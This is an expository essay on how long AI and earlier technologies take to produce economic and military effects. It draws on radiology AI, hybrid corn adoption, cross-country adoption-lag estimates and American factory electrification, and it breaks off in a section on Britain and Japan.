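# How Quickly AI Capability Turns into Economic and Military Effects: The Evidence

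## The steps from a capability to its effects, and how the delay is measured

An artificial intelligence (AI) capability is something a system can do under test conditions, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Economic and military effects come later, sometimes much later. The translation lag is the time from the first demonstration of a capability to a measurable change in output, employment or military results, and its length largely determines how much a lead in AI is worth. If the lag is short, a firm or state that is ahead soon turns its lead into wealth or military power, and others have little time to respond. If it is long, rivals can copy the technology, workers can retrain, governments can write rules, and the lead may disappear before it produces wealth or military power.

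The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has built a theory of national power on this delay. As Brookings (2026) summarises it, a country can grow strong by monopolising invention in a few leading sectors or by effectively diffusing a general-purpose technology. Diffusion is the spread of a technology among the people, firms, states or armed forces that could use it. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, is used in many sectors, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. If Ding is right about the second route, the country with the best laboratories may not gain the most.

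The path from a capability to its effects has six steps. Somebody invents the technology, and somebody turns it into a usable product. The first users adopt it, then use it for more and more of their work, then reorganise that work around it. The sixth step, an effect that appears in the statistics, usually comes only after the other five. Any step can take years, and a technology can also stop partway.

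### Medical scans, from benchmark to hospital

Reading medical scans is a good capability to follow through the six steps because it arrived early and the images were already digital. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists. A year later, a model called CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of board-certified radiologists. *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (Mousa, September 2025) traces what happened after that.

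Invention stalls where training data is scarce. Developers of radiology models need many annotated scans of each condition, so they have concentrated on a few conditions. Stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60% of the models but only a minority of American imaging.

The next delay comes in turning a model into a product. Accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from a hospital that did not supply the test data, partly because hospitals use different equipment and record data differently. The product then needs regulatory approval. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 1,430 AI devices by the end of 2025, 1,094 of them in radiology. Approval is therefore no longer rare, except for devices that work without a doctor. The maker of an assistive tool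 only has to match tools already on the market, while the maker of an autonomous one must show that it will reject any scan it is not able to assess. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* reports that in September 2026 the Berlin company Vara won European certification for software that can close a breast-screening case without a radiologist looking at it. The certification came nine years after CheXNet and covers only exams that look clearly normal. Software that drafts reports is at an earlier stage in the United States. Aidoc (2026) announced in June that the FDA had given its product a designation that is meant to speed up access but is not a clearance.

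A certified product still needs a buyer who can bear the liability. Mousa found that malpractice insurers often cover only readings that a licensed physician has reviewed, and a hospital without cover cannot let software sign a report. PharmaShots' *Vara Gains CE Certification for Autonomous Breast Cancer Screening AI* notes that Vara's rollout also depends on national guidelines and clinical readiness. Even so, the share of European radiologists actively using AI rose from 20% in 2018 to 48% in 2024, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI in Radiology*, a vendor's survey of the field.

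That 48% measures the extensive margin, the share of potential users who use a technology at all. The intensive margin, which is how much adopters use it, is much smaller in radiology. Most models detect one finding in one type of image, so a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover even a modest part of a day's work. In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says detection tools can also slow radiologists down, because somebody has to sort the true flags from the false ones.

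Larger gains usually come only after reorganisation, which requires complementary investment, meaning the spending on reorganisation, training, equipment and infrastructure that a technology needs before it yields a return. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo) gives the example of the motor car, which needed roads, petrol stations and repair services. Breast screening mainly needs a change in staffing rules. European programmes have two readers look at every mammogram, and by Vara's count about 97% of the images are normal. Autonomous software saves labour there only once a programme stops assigning readers to those images. Workloads fall sooner where the task is self-contained. British cancer centres use software to outline tumours and organs before radiotherapy, and an oncologist checks the outlines. AuntMinnieEurope's *More work than relief* gives Royal College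 of Radiologists figures for 2025 in which 76% of the centres that do this report a lower workload, though these are the centres' own impressions and not timings.

The last step is a measurable effect. For a whole economy, the usual measure is total factor productivity, which is output relative to the combined input of labour and capital. A hospital that reads 10% more scans with the same staff and machines has raised its total factor productivity by 10%, whereas adding 10% more staff and machines to read those scans would leave it unchanged.

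People expected employment in radiology to change, and it moved in the opposite direction from Hinton's forecast. American residency programmes offered a record 1,208 posts in 2025. Part of Mousa's explanation is that interpreting images took up only 36% of radiologists' time in a 2012 study of three hospitals (the share may well be far higher for radiologists who read scans remotely). The other part is demand. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists at Vancouver General became 27% more productive on plain X-rays and 98% more productive on CT scans within a year. Nobody laid radiologists off, and the American rate of imaging per 1,000 insured patients rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. Steady employment is therefore weak evidence that a technology has had no economic effect, because cheaper and more plentiful scans are also an economic effect.

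An older generation of software failed at the last step. The FDA approved computer-aided detection for mammograms in 1998, the federal insurer Medicare began to pay for it in 2001, and by 2010 radiologists were using it on about 74% of American mammograms. Yet in a comparison of 43 clinics, the seven that had adopted the software were doing 20% more biopsies and finding no more cancer. Medicare stopped paying extra in 2018. Anyone who measured the software's effect by counting its users would have recorded a quick success, even though the comparison showed no increase in cancers found.

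Brookings distinguishes three measures of AI progress: what models can do, how productive particular workers become at particular tasks, and how productive a sector or an economy becomes. Model capabilities can improve fast while both productivity measures lag.

### The adoption curve

Adoption is the easiest of the steps to measure, because a survey can count users. Over time the share of users tends to trace an S. It creeps up at first, climbs steeply in the middle and flattens out as it nears its final level. The standard formula for such a path is the logistic curve:

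share = ceiling / (1 + exp(−(a + bt)))

Here *share* is the fraction of potential users who have adopted the technology at time *t*, counted in years from any convenient date. The *ceiling* is the level at which adoption finally settles, which may be well below 100%. The number *b* sets the speed of adoption. The number *a* shifts the curve earlier or later in time, and the share reaches half the ceiling when *t* equals −a/b. *Exp* means the constant *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power in the brackets. In any year the share grows at the rate b × share × (1 − share/ceiling), so growth is slow when there are few users and slow again when the share is near the ceiling.

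How long the steep part lasts depends on *b* alone. Rearranging the formula gives

ln(share / (ceiling − share)) = a + bt

When the share is 10% of the ceiling, the left side is ln(1/9), or about −2.2. At 90% it is ln(9), or about +2.2, so the right side must rise by about 4.4 in between. Since it rises by *b* each year, going from 10% to 90% takes about 4.4/*b* years, which is a little over four years if *b* is 1 and about 22 years if *b* is 0.2.

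While the share of adopters is still tiny, the logistic formula reduces to exponential growth at rate *b*, whether adoption will eventually level off at 20% or 100%. Early data can therefore show how fast adoption is growing but not where it will stop. The curve also describes the extensive margin (how many adopt) far better than the intensive margin (how heavily each adopter uses the technology). Fink and colleagues point to earlier research in which measures of technology use that included the intensive margin did not typically follow a logistic path. Electricity consumption per person, for instance, has no natural ceiling, unlike the share of people who use electricity.

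### Hybrid corn

The classic application is Griliches's *Hybrid Corn* (1957), which fitted logistic curves to the share of corn acreage that farmers in 31 American states planted with hybrid varieties. Breeders make hybrid seed by inbreeding lines of corn for several generations and then crossing them. The usual estimate was that hybrid corn yielded 15 to 20% more than traditional corn.

Iowa adopted hybrid corn first and fastest. It passed 10% of its ceiling in about 1936, and its *b* of 1.02 implies that going from 10% to 90% took 4.3 years. This is consistent with the raw data, in which hybrids covered 6% of Iowa's corn acreage in 1935 and 90% in 1940. Alabama, with a ceiling of 80%, reached 10% of that ceiling around 1948, and its *b* of 0.51 implies a spread that took twice as long as Iowa's. Tennessee started about five years before Alabama but had a *b* of only 0.34, which implies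 13 years. An early start evidently did not guarantee a fast spread, and Griliches explained the two separately.

When adoption started in an area depended mainly on suppliers. No single hybrid suited the whole country, so breeders had to develop seed for each locality, and seed companies went first to the places where a dense market promised the most profit. Satisfactory hybrids did not reach the South until the mid-1940s. Griliches separated the lag in availability from the lag in acceptance, and warned against blaming southern farmers for the first. How quickly farmers accepted hybrids depended on their own profit. A 15 to 20% gain adds more bushels on land that already yields well, so farmers there switched fastest. Profit also explained the ceilings on adoption. In the dry western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, hybrid seed was profitable only on better or irrigated land,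 and adoption levelled off at about 30 to 60%.

Griliches (1960) showed in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* that almost no farmer planted all his corn with hybrid seed on the first try. The acreage share in these curves therefore rose both because new farmers adopted the seed and because earlier adopters planted more of it. As a result, adoption was further along when measured by farmers who had tried the seed than when measured by acres.

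Sutch (2008), in *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests*, disputes the view that profit drove the adoption of hybrid corn. He argues that hybrids had no clear economic advantage when farmers planted in 1936, and that early adopters were responding to a campaign by the US Department of Agriculture. The department's head, Henry A. Wallace, had founded the largest hybrid seed company and still held a stake in it. On this account, the next group of farmers adopted hybrids because one experimental variety withstood the droughts of 1934 and 1936, and later varieties were better. Sutch's own data from the Iowa field trials show hybrids outyielding traditional corn in nearly every district and year from 1926 to 1940, so the dispute is over whether the extra yield was profitable. The adoption curve cannot settle this, because a model in which farmers simply copy their neighbours produces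 the same S-shaped curve. A close fit is therefore evidence about the speed of adoption but hardly any about its cause.

The effect of hybrid corn on yields is harder to measure than its adoption. American corn yields averaged about 25 bushels an acre before 1936 and 135 in 2000–2002. But the new varieties needed synthetic fertiliser to reach their potential. They also allowed denser planting, which left no room for horses between the rows, so farmers needed tractors. Sutch concludes that nobody can divide the gain among seed, fertiliser and tractors. The same problem will often arise with technologies that depend on complementary investment.

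### When the clock starts and stops

A logistic curve never reaches zero, so Griliches had to choose a starting point for adoption. He chose 10% of the ceiling, which he took as a sign that good seed was on sale in commercial quantities. Starting at 1% would have lengthened the measured adoption time by 2.4/b years, where b is the curve's growth-rate coefficient. That is a little over two years in Iowa and seven in Tennessee.

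The measured lag changes far more if the count starts before the adoption curve. The geneticist George Shull proposed crossing inbred lines of corn in 1908. Donald Jones found a practical way to produce the seed, the double cross, in 1918. The first sale in Iowa followed in 1924, and experiment stations in Iowa and Indiana began to distribute hybrids in commercial quantities in 1933. The count can end when hybrids reached 10% or 90% of Iowa's corn acreage, or in 1960, when they covered 96% of the country's. These start and end points give the following lags in years.

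| Clock starts at | 10% of Iowa (1936) | 90% of Iowa (1940) | 96% of the US (1960) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea (1908) | 28 | 32 | 52 |
| Workable method (1918) | 18 | 22 | 42 |
| First sale in Iowa (1924) | 12 | 16 | 36 |
| Commercial quantities (1933) | 3 | 7 | 27 |

All twelve figures are correct, so someone could call the spread of hybrid corn fast or slow depending on which one they chose. The delay for computer-aided diagnosis from medical scans also depends on the starting point, which can be the mammogram software of 1998 or CheXNet in 2017.

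A comparison between technologies therefore means little unless both delays are measured between the same steps. Much of the historical research uses the adoption lag, the time from a technology's invention to its arrival in use in a given country, which Fink and colleagues put at 41 years on average. This is only part of the translation lag, because it leaves out the years of heavier use and reorganisation after arrival. For AI, people often measure from a product launch, long after the invention.

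People disagree about how long AI's effects will take even when they measure the delay between the same two points. The fast view is that AI will pass through these steps in a few years or less, because it is software that reaches users over networks and devices they already have, and because it can do part of the work of integrating itself. The slow view, which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend, is that the effects will take decades, because organisations, regulators and users set the pace of most of the steps and do not move faster when models improve faster.

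## Two centuries of technology adoption in 139 countries

Nobody recorded the year each new technology reached each country. Researchers have only statistics of use, such as tonnes of shipping, kilowatt-hours of electricity or numbers of computers, and many of these series begin decades after the technology arrived. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) found a way to infer arrival dates from these statistics. The 41-year average lag that Fink and colleagues report comes from a later version of the same method.

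### Inferring an arrival date from a curve

The method relies on the way growth in use slows down. In the working-paper version of the article, Comin and Hobijn (2008) treat a technology as a stream of versions: the first tractor, then a better tractor, and so on. A country that has just begun to adopt has only a few versions, and each new one adds a lot to what it can do with the technology. Later versions add proportionately less. Use therefore climbs steeply after arrival and then ever more slowly, and the sharpness of the bend depends on how long ago the country started. Their equation, with their chosen constants filled in, is

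m = b₁ + y + b₂t + b₃[0.3 ln(t − T) − 0.7(y − l)]

Here *m* is the logarithm of the amount in use in year *t*, *y* is the logarithm of GDP, and *y − l* is the logarithm of GDP per person. *T* is the year of arrival, so the adoption lag is *T* minus the year of invention. The number b₁ is the height of the country's curve, b₂ is a trend that all countries share, and b₃ sets how strongly the curve bends.

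*T* appears only in ln(t − T), which rises by about 1/(t − T) a year. Five years after arrival it rises by about 0.2 a year, and after fifty years by about 0.02. Suppose that, with the common trend and the effects of income removed, use of a technology grew by 10% a year in 1950 and 5% a year in 1960. Growth halved, so the time since arrival must have doubled, from 10 years to 20, which puts arrival in 1940.

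The height of the curve does not affect the estimated arrival date. Comin and Hobijn date steamships and motor ships from 1788, when the first American patent for a steamboat design was issued, and their curves imply arrival in 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. Japan's curve is higher than Argentina's, but it is also steeper, so Japan's estimated date is later. These dates best fit the whole curve, and the first steamship in a port may have come earlier.

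Comin and Hobijn estimated b₂ and b₃ from American data, which they trusted most, and imposed the same values on every other country. This strong assumption has held up fairly well. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) let the bend differ from country to country. They could not reject the common value in 94% of cases, and the new lags had a correlation of 0.91 with the old ones.

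A more serious weakness is that the method often gives no usable answer. Comin and Hobijn threw out nearly a third of their 1,278 estimates because they implied that a country had adopted a technology more than ten years before it was invented. Some series were too noisy to show a bend, and others began too late. In some African countries, after decolonisation or civil war, the curve bent the wrong way.

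The published article covers 15 technologies and 166 countries and estimates an average adoption lag of 45 years. A minority of very long lags raise the average. In the 2008 version, the average was 47 years and the median was 35. Using their growth model, Comin and Hobijn also estimate that differences in the timing of adoption account for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries, if the 15 technologies are typical of all the others.

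### Lags from spindles to 4G

Fink and colleagues extended the analysis to 31 technologies in 139 countries, adding solar power, wind power, electric cars and three generations of mobile network to the older list. Their average of 41 years is close to the 42 that Comin and Mestieri found for 25 technologies, as expected, since the two studies use largely the same data. The averages for individual technologies differ greatly.

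| Technology | Invention date used | Average lag (years) | Lag for the middle 80% of countries (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spindles (for spinning thread) | 1779 | 117 | 35 to 171 |
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 | 17 to 122 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 19 to 71 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 12 to 66 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 11 to 17 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 | 36 to 38 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 1 to 9 |
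| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 | −1 to 4 |

A lag of −1 means the curve implies arrival a year before the invention date. A one-year error hardly matters for spindles, but it is half the average lag for 4G.

To measure the trend, Fink and colleagues regressed the logarithm of the lag on the year of invention:

ln(lag) = 4.35 − 0.0111 × (year of invention − 1820)

The expected lag shrinks by about 1.1%, a factor of exp(−0.0111), for each year later that a technology was invented. Over a century the factor is exp(−1.11), or 0.33, so the lag falls by about two thirds. The fitted lag is 77 years for an invention of 1820, 26 years for one of 1920 and 8 years for one of 2020.

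For the countries that lead in AI, the figures for advanced economies are more relevant than the world average. Nearly three quarters of the estimates come from developing economies, where the adoption lag was longer at first and fell faster, by 1.2% for each year later that a technology was invented. In advanced economies the lag fell by 0.7% per year, or about half over a century, and the date of invention explains only a fifth of the variation. Neither trend can continue indefinitely. The two fitted lines cross for technologies invented around 1980, and extending them past that point would imply that poorer countries get new technologies first.

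For inventions after 1990 the fall looks far steeper, at 5.7% per year of invention. At that rate the lag would halve every 12 years. But this estimate comes from only three technologies, 2G, 3G and 4G, whose average lags are 8, 7 and 2 years, so most of the fall happened in the single step from 3G to 4G. It uses 90 country estimates, and just 12 of them are for advanced economies. All three technologies are also generations of the same thing. A company installing 4G usually had masts, licences and paying customers already, so much of the complementary investment was in place before the clock started. (The paper's abstract gives a lag of 15 years for technologies after 2000, which is hard to reconcile with its own estimates of 7 years for 3G and 2 for 4G.)

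### How heavily countries use what they adopt

A country can receive a technology early and still use little of it. Fink and colleagues measure how much a country uses a technology, the intensive margin, by the height of the curve, after allowing for income and the date of arrival. They report that developing economies use technologies at about 53% of the intensity of advanced ones. That figure may be too high, because it seems to include the advanced economies in the average. Their regression that separates the two groups gives 44% for developing economies.

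The gap varies widely by technology. Average intensity is 24% of the advanced level for cars, 28% for telephones, 44% for the internet and 50% for personal computers. Mobile networks are the exception, at 110% for 2G, 98% for 3G and 135% for 4G. Fink and colleagues interpret this as leapfrogging, in which countries skipped fixed telephone lines and went straight to mobile.

A simpler explanation for at least part of it is that the figures for mobile networks count everyone who lives within range of a signal, whether or not they own a phone. Mobile phones appear in the data as a separate technology, measured by number of users, and their average intensity is 43%, much like that of the internet. The 4G result is therefore good evidence that companies built networks in poorer countries, but weak evidence that people there use them heavily.

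How heavily a country uses technology has mattered a great deal for its income. The average income of Western countries was 1.9 times that of the rest of the world in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. When Comin and Mestieri put their estimates of adoption lags and intensity of use into a growth model, it reproduced about three quarters of this widening. Late arrival of technology explains much of the divergence in the nineteenth century. In the twentieth century, new technologies reached poorer countries with ever shorter delays, but these countries still fell behind because the gap in intensity of use was growing.

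### How much of the shortening is real

The lags of the newest technologies depend heavily on the choice of invention date. Fink and colleagues date electric cars from an experimental city car that General Motors displayed in 1973, which gives an average lag of 37 years. They date 4G from its commercial introduction in Norway in 2009, when the engineering was already finished, which gives a lag of 2 years. They list mobile phones as a separate technology, dated from the first call from a portable handset, also in 1973. If they treated 4G as an improvement to the mobile phone and counted from that call, its lag would be 38 years, about as long as the electric car's.

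One way to test the trend is to compare only technologies dated from the same kind of event. Rail and electricity, like 4G, are dated from the opening of a commercial service: the first scheduled railway in 1825 and the Pearl Street power station in New York in 1882. Their lags are 75 and 49 years, compared with 2 to 8 years for the mobile networks. Other technologies are dated from a first working example. Their lags are 51 years for the telephone (1876), 39 for cars (1885), 28 for passenger aviation (1903) and 14 for both personal computers and mobile phones (1973). The lag shortens in both groups, so inconsistent dating cannot be the whole explanation. But the second group also includes electric cars, with a lag of 37 years, and solar cells, invented at Bell Labs in 1954, with a lag of 56.

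Another problem is that only 57% of the estimates met the paper's conditions. The lag had to be statistically significant and could not imply adoption more than ten years before the invention. The share was well below that for the technologies behind the claimed acceleration. It was 39% for the three mobile networks together, and for 2G only 23 of 110 countries passed. The 2G data begin in 2000, nine years after the first launch, when the early adopters had probably already passed the bend in the curve.

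The start of a data series can also determine the estimated arrival date. The equation uses the logarithm of the years since arrival, which must be a positive number, so the estimated arrival cannot be later than a country's first recorded figure. For tractors, the estimated lag is 69 years both for the median country and for the country at the 99th percentile, which puts arrival in 1961 in both. The estimates for fertiliser also cluster in 1961. Farmers in dozens of countries are unlikely to have first received tractors and fertiliser in the same year, so 1961 is more likely the year the statistics begin. For electric cars, the average arrival date of 2010 is also the first year of data.

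Comin and Mestieri chose 25 major technologies from a data set of 104, keeping those that had spread widely in both rich and poor countries and had records covering the early years. This excluded technologies that failed or stayed in a few rich countries, although they assumed the sample was representative. The average delay for new technologies in general must therefore be longer, and some are never adopted.

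This selection also makes recent lags look shorter than older ones, because the only recent inventions available for study are those that spread quickly. The data end in 2023, so the longest lag they could record for 4G is 14 years, whereas spindles have had more than two centuries to reach the slowest countries. An invention from 2001 with the average lag of 41 years would not arrive until 2042, too late for any current data set to include.

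The problems of dating and selection are worst for the newest technologies, so the trend among older ones is more reliable. When Fink and colleagues leave out the mobile networks, the lag still falls by 0.92% for each year later a technology was invented, or about 60% over a century (about 43% in advanced economies). Lags also began to shorten well before digital technology. Comin and Hobijn, whose data stop in 2003, found that lags fell by about 4.3 years for each decade later a technology was invented, at almost the same pace before and after 1950.

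New technologies therefore probably reach most countries much sooner now than they did in the nineteenth century. The case for a sudden acceleration since 1990 is weak, because it depends on three generations of mobile network. A recent invention also does not always have a short lag. Fink and colleagues estimate that the technology explains 58% of the variation in lags and the country 28%. They date the personal computer and the electric car to the same year, but estimate lags for the two that differ by 23 years.

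## Electric motors in American factories, 1899 to 1929

Fink and colleagues date electricity from the opening of a New York power station in 1882, so by their measure the United States had almost no adoption lag. A manufacturer probably first drove machinery with an electric motor in 1883. Yet factory productivity did not surge until the 1920s, which has made the electric motor the standard example of a long translation lag. The economic historian Paul David made the case famous while looking for a parallel to the computers of his day. David (1989) wrote in *Computer And Dynamo* that people in 1900 might well have said that dynamos (electric generators) were "everywhere but in the economic statistics".

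David (1990) estimated that electric motors made up about 5% of the power capacity driving factory machinery around 1900 and took roughly two more decades to reach half. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, give the share as just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. Total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades before 1919, then by more than 5% a year until 1929.

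### From one engine to a motor on every machine

In a nineteenth-century factory, one steam engine or water wheel turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion from the shafts to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts (Devine 1982, *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*). Other belts ran between floors through holes in the ceilings. The shafts and belts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and friction consumed between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. If the engine or a main shaft broke, a whole room or the whole factory stopped.

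Manufacturers at first replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, so in some textile mills one motor drove more than a thousand looms.

Under group drive, which spread from the 1890s, each group of machines had a short shaft and its own motor. The General Electric works at Schenectady used 43 motors to turn 5,260 feet of shafting. One department could run while another stood idle, and firms could arrange departments more freely because a short shaft could point in any direction. Within a department, however, the machines still stood in line along a shaft.

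Unit drive put a motor on each machine and removed the shafts. Manufacturers could then place machines in the order in which the work passed through them, so materials no longer travelled back and forth across the factory. Overhead cranes could carry heavy pieces anywhere, since no belts were in the way. Shafting had favoured compact buildings with several floors because, by one textile manufacturer's estimate, every hundred feet of it lost one horsepower to friction. Wires lost much less power over the same distance, which made it practical to spread a factory over a single storey. Walls and roofs could also be lighter and cheaper because they no longer held up heavy shafting.

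Energy savings mattered little, because power accounted for only about 0.5 to 3% of production costs. When the US Government Printing Office gave each press its own motor, it used 12% less electricity per impression with all 13 test presses running. Its chief electrician cared more about the pressroom's output, which had risen by 15%. In 1901 an engineering professor, F. B. Crocker, put the usual gain in output from electric drive at 20 to 30% or more. These figures came from enthusiasts at engineering meetings, who made no allowance for anything else that had changed. But they show that engineers understood the main benefit, higher output, about two decades before it appeared in national statistics, so ignorance of it cannot explain much of the delay.

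### The speed of the spread

In Devine's figures, the electric share of horsepower was 4.8% in 1899 and 53.1% in 1919. Those two points are enough to fit a logistic curve if the ceiling is 100%. In the rearranged formula, ln(share / (ceiling − share)) rises from −2.98 to 0.12, or by about 3.11 in 20 years, so *b* is 0.155 a year. Going from 10% to 90% then takes 4.4/0.155, or about 28 years, compared with a little over four years for hybrid corn in Iowa.

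For 1929 the curve gives 0.12 + 10 × 0.155, or about 1.68, and a share of 1/(1 + exp(−1.68)), which is 84%. The actual share was 78.4%. (Anyone who first rounds the two starting shares to 5% and 50% gets a *b* of about 0.15, a spread of about 30 years and a prediction of 81%.)

| Year | Actual electric share | Curve with a 100% ceiling | Curve with a 90% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 4.8% | fitted | fitted |
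| 1909 | 24.7% | 19% | 20% |
| 1919 | 53.1% | fitted | fitted |
| 1929 | 78.4% | 84% | 79% |
| 1939 | 86.1% | 96% | 88% |

A ceiling of 90% fits the later years better, but an observer in 1919 could not have known to choose it. The choice of ceiling hardly affects the estimated speed, since the lower ceiling implies 27 years from 10% to 90% of the final level.

These shares measure the machinery's capacity, not the work it did. A shared motor only had to meet the average demand of its group, plus a margin, while a motor on a single machine had to meet that machine's peak. Unit drive therefore often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity for the same machines. Some of the rise in the electric share during the 1920s must reflect this extra capacity.

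### Why factories waited

According to David and Wright, the start was slow mainly because it did not pay to replace plant that still worked. Devine's figures fit this explanation. Between 1909 and 1919 the capacity of electric motors more than tripled, but the capacity of the engines and water wheels that drove machinery directly fell by only 1%. In the 1920s that capacity fell by a third. Manufacturers first added motors to what they already owned and scrapped the old engines in large numbers only a decade or more later.

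Cheap power also arrived late. In 1909, 64% of motor capacity in factories ran on electricity that the factories generated themselves, so a firm that wanted motors often needed its own power plant, which many small firms could not afford. Steam turbines and alternating current made it cheaper to generate electricity in large central stations and send it over long distances, but these stations needed large markets. State regulation helped create these markets by largely freeing utilities from the control of town governments. Holding companies could then raise capital for regional networks. Utilities' generating capacity more than tripled between 1907 and 1917 and tripled again by 1929. The real price of their power fell substantially from about 1914–1917, and by 1919 purchased electricity ran 57% of factory motor capacity.

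The machines also had to change. In 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their products to unit drive, and a 1928 textbook still described building the motor into the machine as a trend. Engineers disagreed about whether unit drive was worth the expense, and in 1926 a General Electric engineer still recommended group drive for many uses. Unit drive usually cost more to install, and its full benefits required a new or rebuilt factory. Such construction was easier to finance in the 1920s, when conditions for investment were good.

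### What else changed in the 1920s

Productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major groups of manufacturing industries. The exception was transport equipment, where productivity had already grown unusually fast in the previous decade. David and Wright argue that an acceleration across so many industries must have had a general cause, such as electrification. Capital productivity also rose most in the industries that had electrified most, and this correlation strengthened during the decade.

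Other general changes accompanied electrification, however. Immigration from Europe averaged more than a million people a year in the decade before 1914. The war interrupted it, and American laws passed in the early 1920s ended immigration on that scale. Relative to other prices, hourly wages in industry were 50 to 70% higher after 1920 than ten years earlier, which gave employers a strong reason to use labour more carefully. They raised their hiring standards, and workers changed jobs less often. Ford's assembly line, mechanical handling of materials and continuous chemical processes were also spreading. Ford's openness about how its assembly line worked helped other companies adopt it.

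David and Wright attribute the surge to electrification and the new labour market together. They argue that the two reinforced each other because an integrated electric factory was easily disrupted, which made reliable, long-serving workers more valuable. This is plausible, but it makes electricity's own contribution hard to isolate. In estimates based on growth accounting, which divides growth among its sources, electrification accounts for between a quarter and a half of the growth in manufacturing productivity from 1919 to 1929.

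### Cotton mills in North Carolina

*Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025), which contains those growth-accounting estimates, studies individual factories. The manuscript records of the national manufacturing census no longer exist for this period, so Damron used reports by North Carolina's labour department to follow 714 cotton mills between 1905 and 1926. The share of mills using electricity rose from 5% in 1905 to 83% in 1926, while the share using steam fell from 82% to 17%.

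Better-run mills might have been both more productive and quicker to electrify, so a simple comparison of electric and other mills could mislead. Damron instead estimated

y = α + β × Electric + (mill effect) + (year effect) + error

*y* is the logarithm of a mill's productivity in a given year, and *Electric* is 1 if the mill used electricity and 0 otherwise. The mill effect accounts for permanent differences between mills, and the year effect accounts for changes that affected all mills at once. β therefore measures how much productivity changed when a mill electrified, relative to mills that did not change their power source at the time.

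After a mill electrified, output per worker rose by about 10% and total factor productivity by about 9%. The method cannot rule out the effect of another change made at the same time, such as hiring a new manager. But a mill's earlier productivity did not predict when it would electrify, which makes it less likely that the most successful mills simply went first. Electrified mills had more horsepower and more spindles per worker, but this explains little of the gain. Damron attributes most of it to reorganisation. Night shifts and better products have also been proposed as explanations, but electrified mills were no more likely to run night shifts and their products did not measurably improve. The best-paid men earned about 4.5% more after a mill electrified and the best-paid women about 3% more, while the lowest wages did not change.

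Damron's account, like the national one, attributes the delays partly to old factories and equipment. Only 19 of the 136 mills that opened after 1919 did not use electricity, and three of those had moved into existing factories. Distance from a hydroelectric plant also mattered. In industries other than textiles, factories within 30 km of one were more likely to use electricity than those more than 70 km away, but factories between 30 and 70 km away were not.

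The evidence on finance is weaker. In 1915 corporations were 26 percentage points more likely to use electricity than individual owners, but the gap shrinks to about 3 points after adjusting for industry and capital invested. Corporations may have electrified more because they could raise more money, or because they were already large.

A 9% gain is much too small to explain the productivity growth of the 1920s. At 5.3% a year, productivity rises by 68% in a decade, and the growth-accounting estimates attribute a quarter to a half of that growth to electricity, which amounts to a gain of 14 to 30%. Even if every American factory had gone from no electricity to full use of it within the decade and gained as much as these mills, the total would fall short of those estimates. Cotton mills may have benefited less than other factories. Damron's estimates for other industries are larger, but the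 records for those industries are harder to link from year to year. The mill-by-mill comparison also leaves out much of the advantage of factories designed for electricity from the start, because a mill that was always electric has no earlier period without electricity for comparison.

### Adoption without reorganisation

Electric motors do not appear to have raised productivity as soon as factories installed them, because productivity grew more slowly in the decade when the electric share rose faster. Motors gained 28 percentage points of factory drive between 1909 and 1919 and 25 points between 1919 and 1929. Total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by 0.2% a year in the first decade and 5.3% a year in the second, according to *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003).

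The war exaggerates this contrast. David and Wright suggest it may have delayed some investment in factories until the 1920s. But output per worker grew by only 1.5% a year between 1899 and 1914, before the United States entered the war, compared with 5.1% from 1919 to 1929. The electric share had already passed 24% by 1909, so a good part of the lag must have come after manufacturers bought their first motors.

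The usual explanation is that motors mostly turned shafts in the earlier decades, and that unit drive took over after World War I. Nobody collected national figures on the type of drive, so Devine inferred the date of the change from engineering debates, the design of machines, the spread of utility power and the size of motors. Motor size is only mild support, since the average for motors running on purchased power fell only from 9.3 horsepower in 1919 to 8.2 in 1929.

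The North Carolina mills provide more direct evidence. Mills that ran entirely on electricity produced roughly 10% more per worker than mills without it. Those that combined it with steam or water produced about 1% more, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This comparison does not adjust for permanent differences between mills, so it is weaker than Damron's main result, but it still suggests that manufacturers gained little by adding motors to an old system. The output figures cover only 1912 to 1926, so the mills that converted during the study did not wait decades to benefit. The long delay was therefore mainly in making the complementary investment, which was rebuilding factories around the motor, and much less in waiting for results afterward.

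### Britain and Japan

Britain's productivity followed a pattern similar to America's, as we would expect if the technology alone caused the lag. David and Wright report that total factor productivity in British manufacturing grew by 0.6% a year before 1914 and by 1.9% a year from 1924 to 1937. Capital per unit of output fell in every group of British manufacturing industries, as it did in almost every American one.

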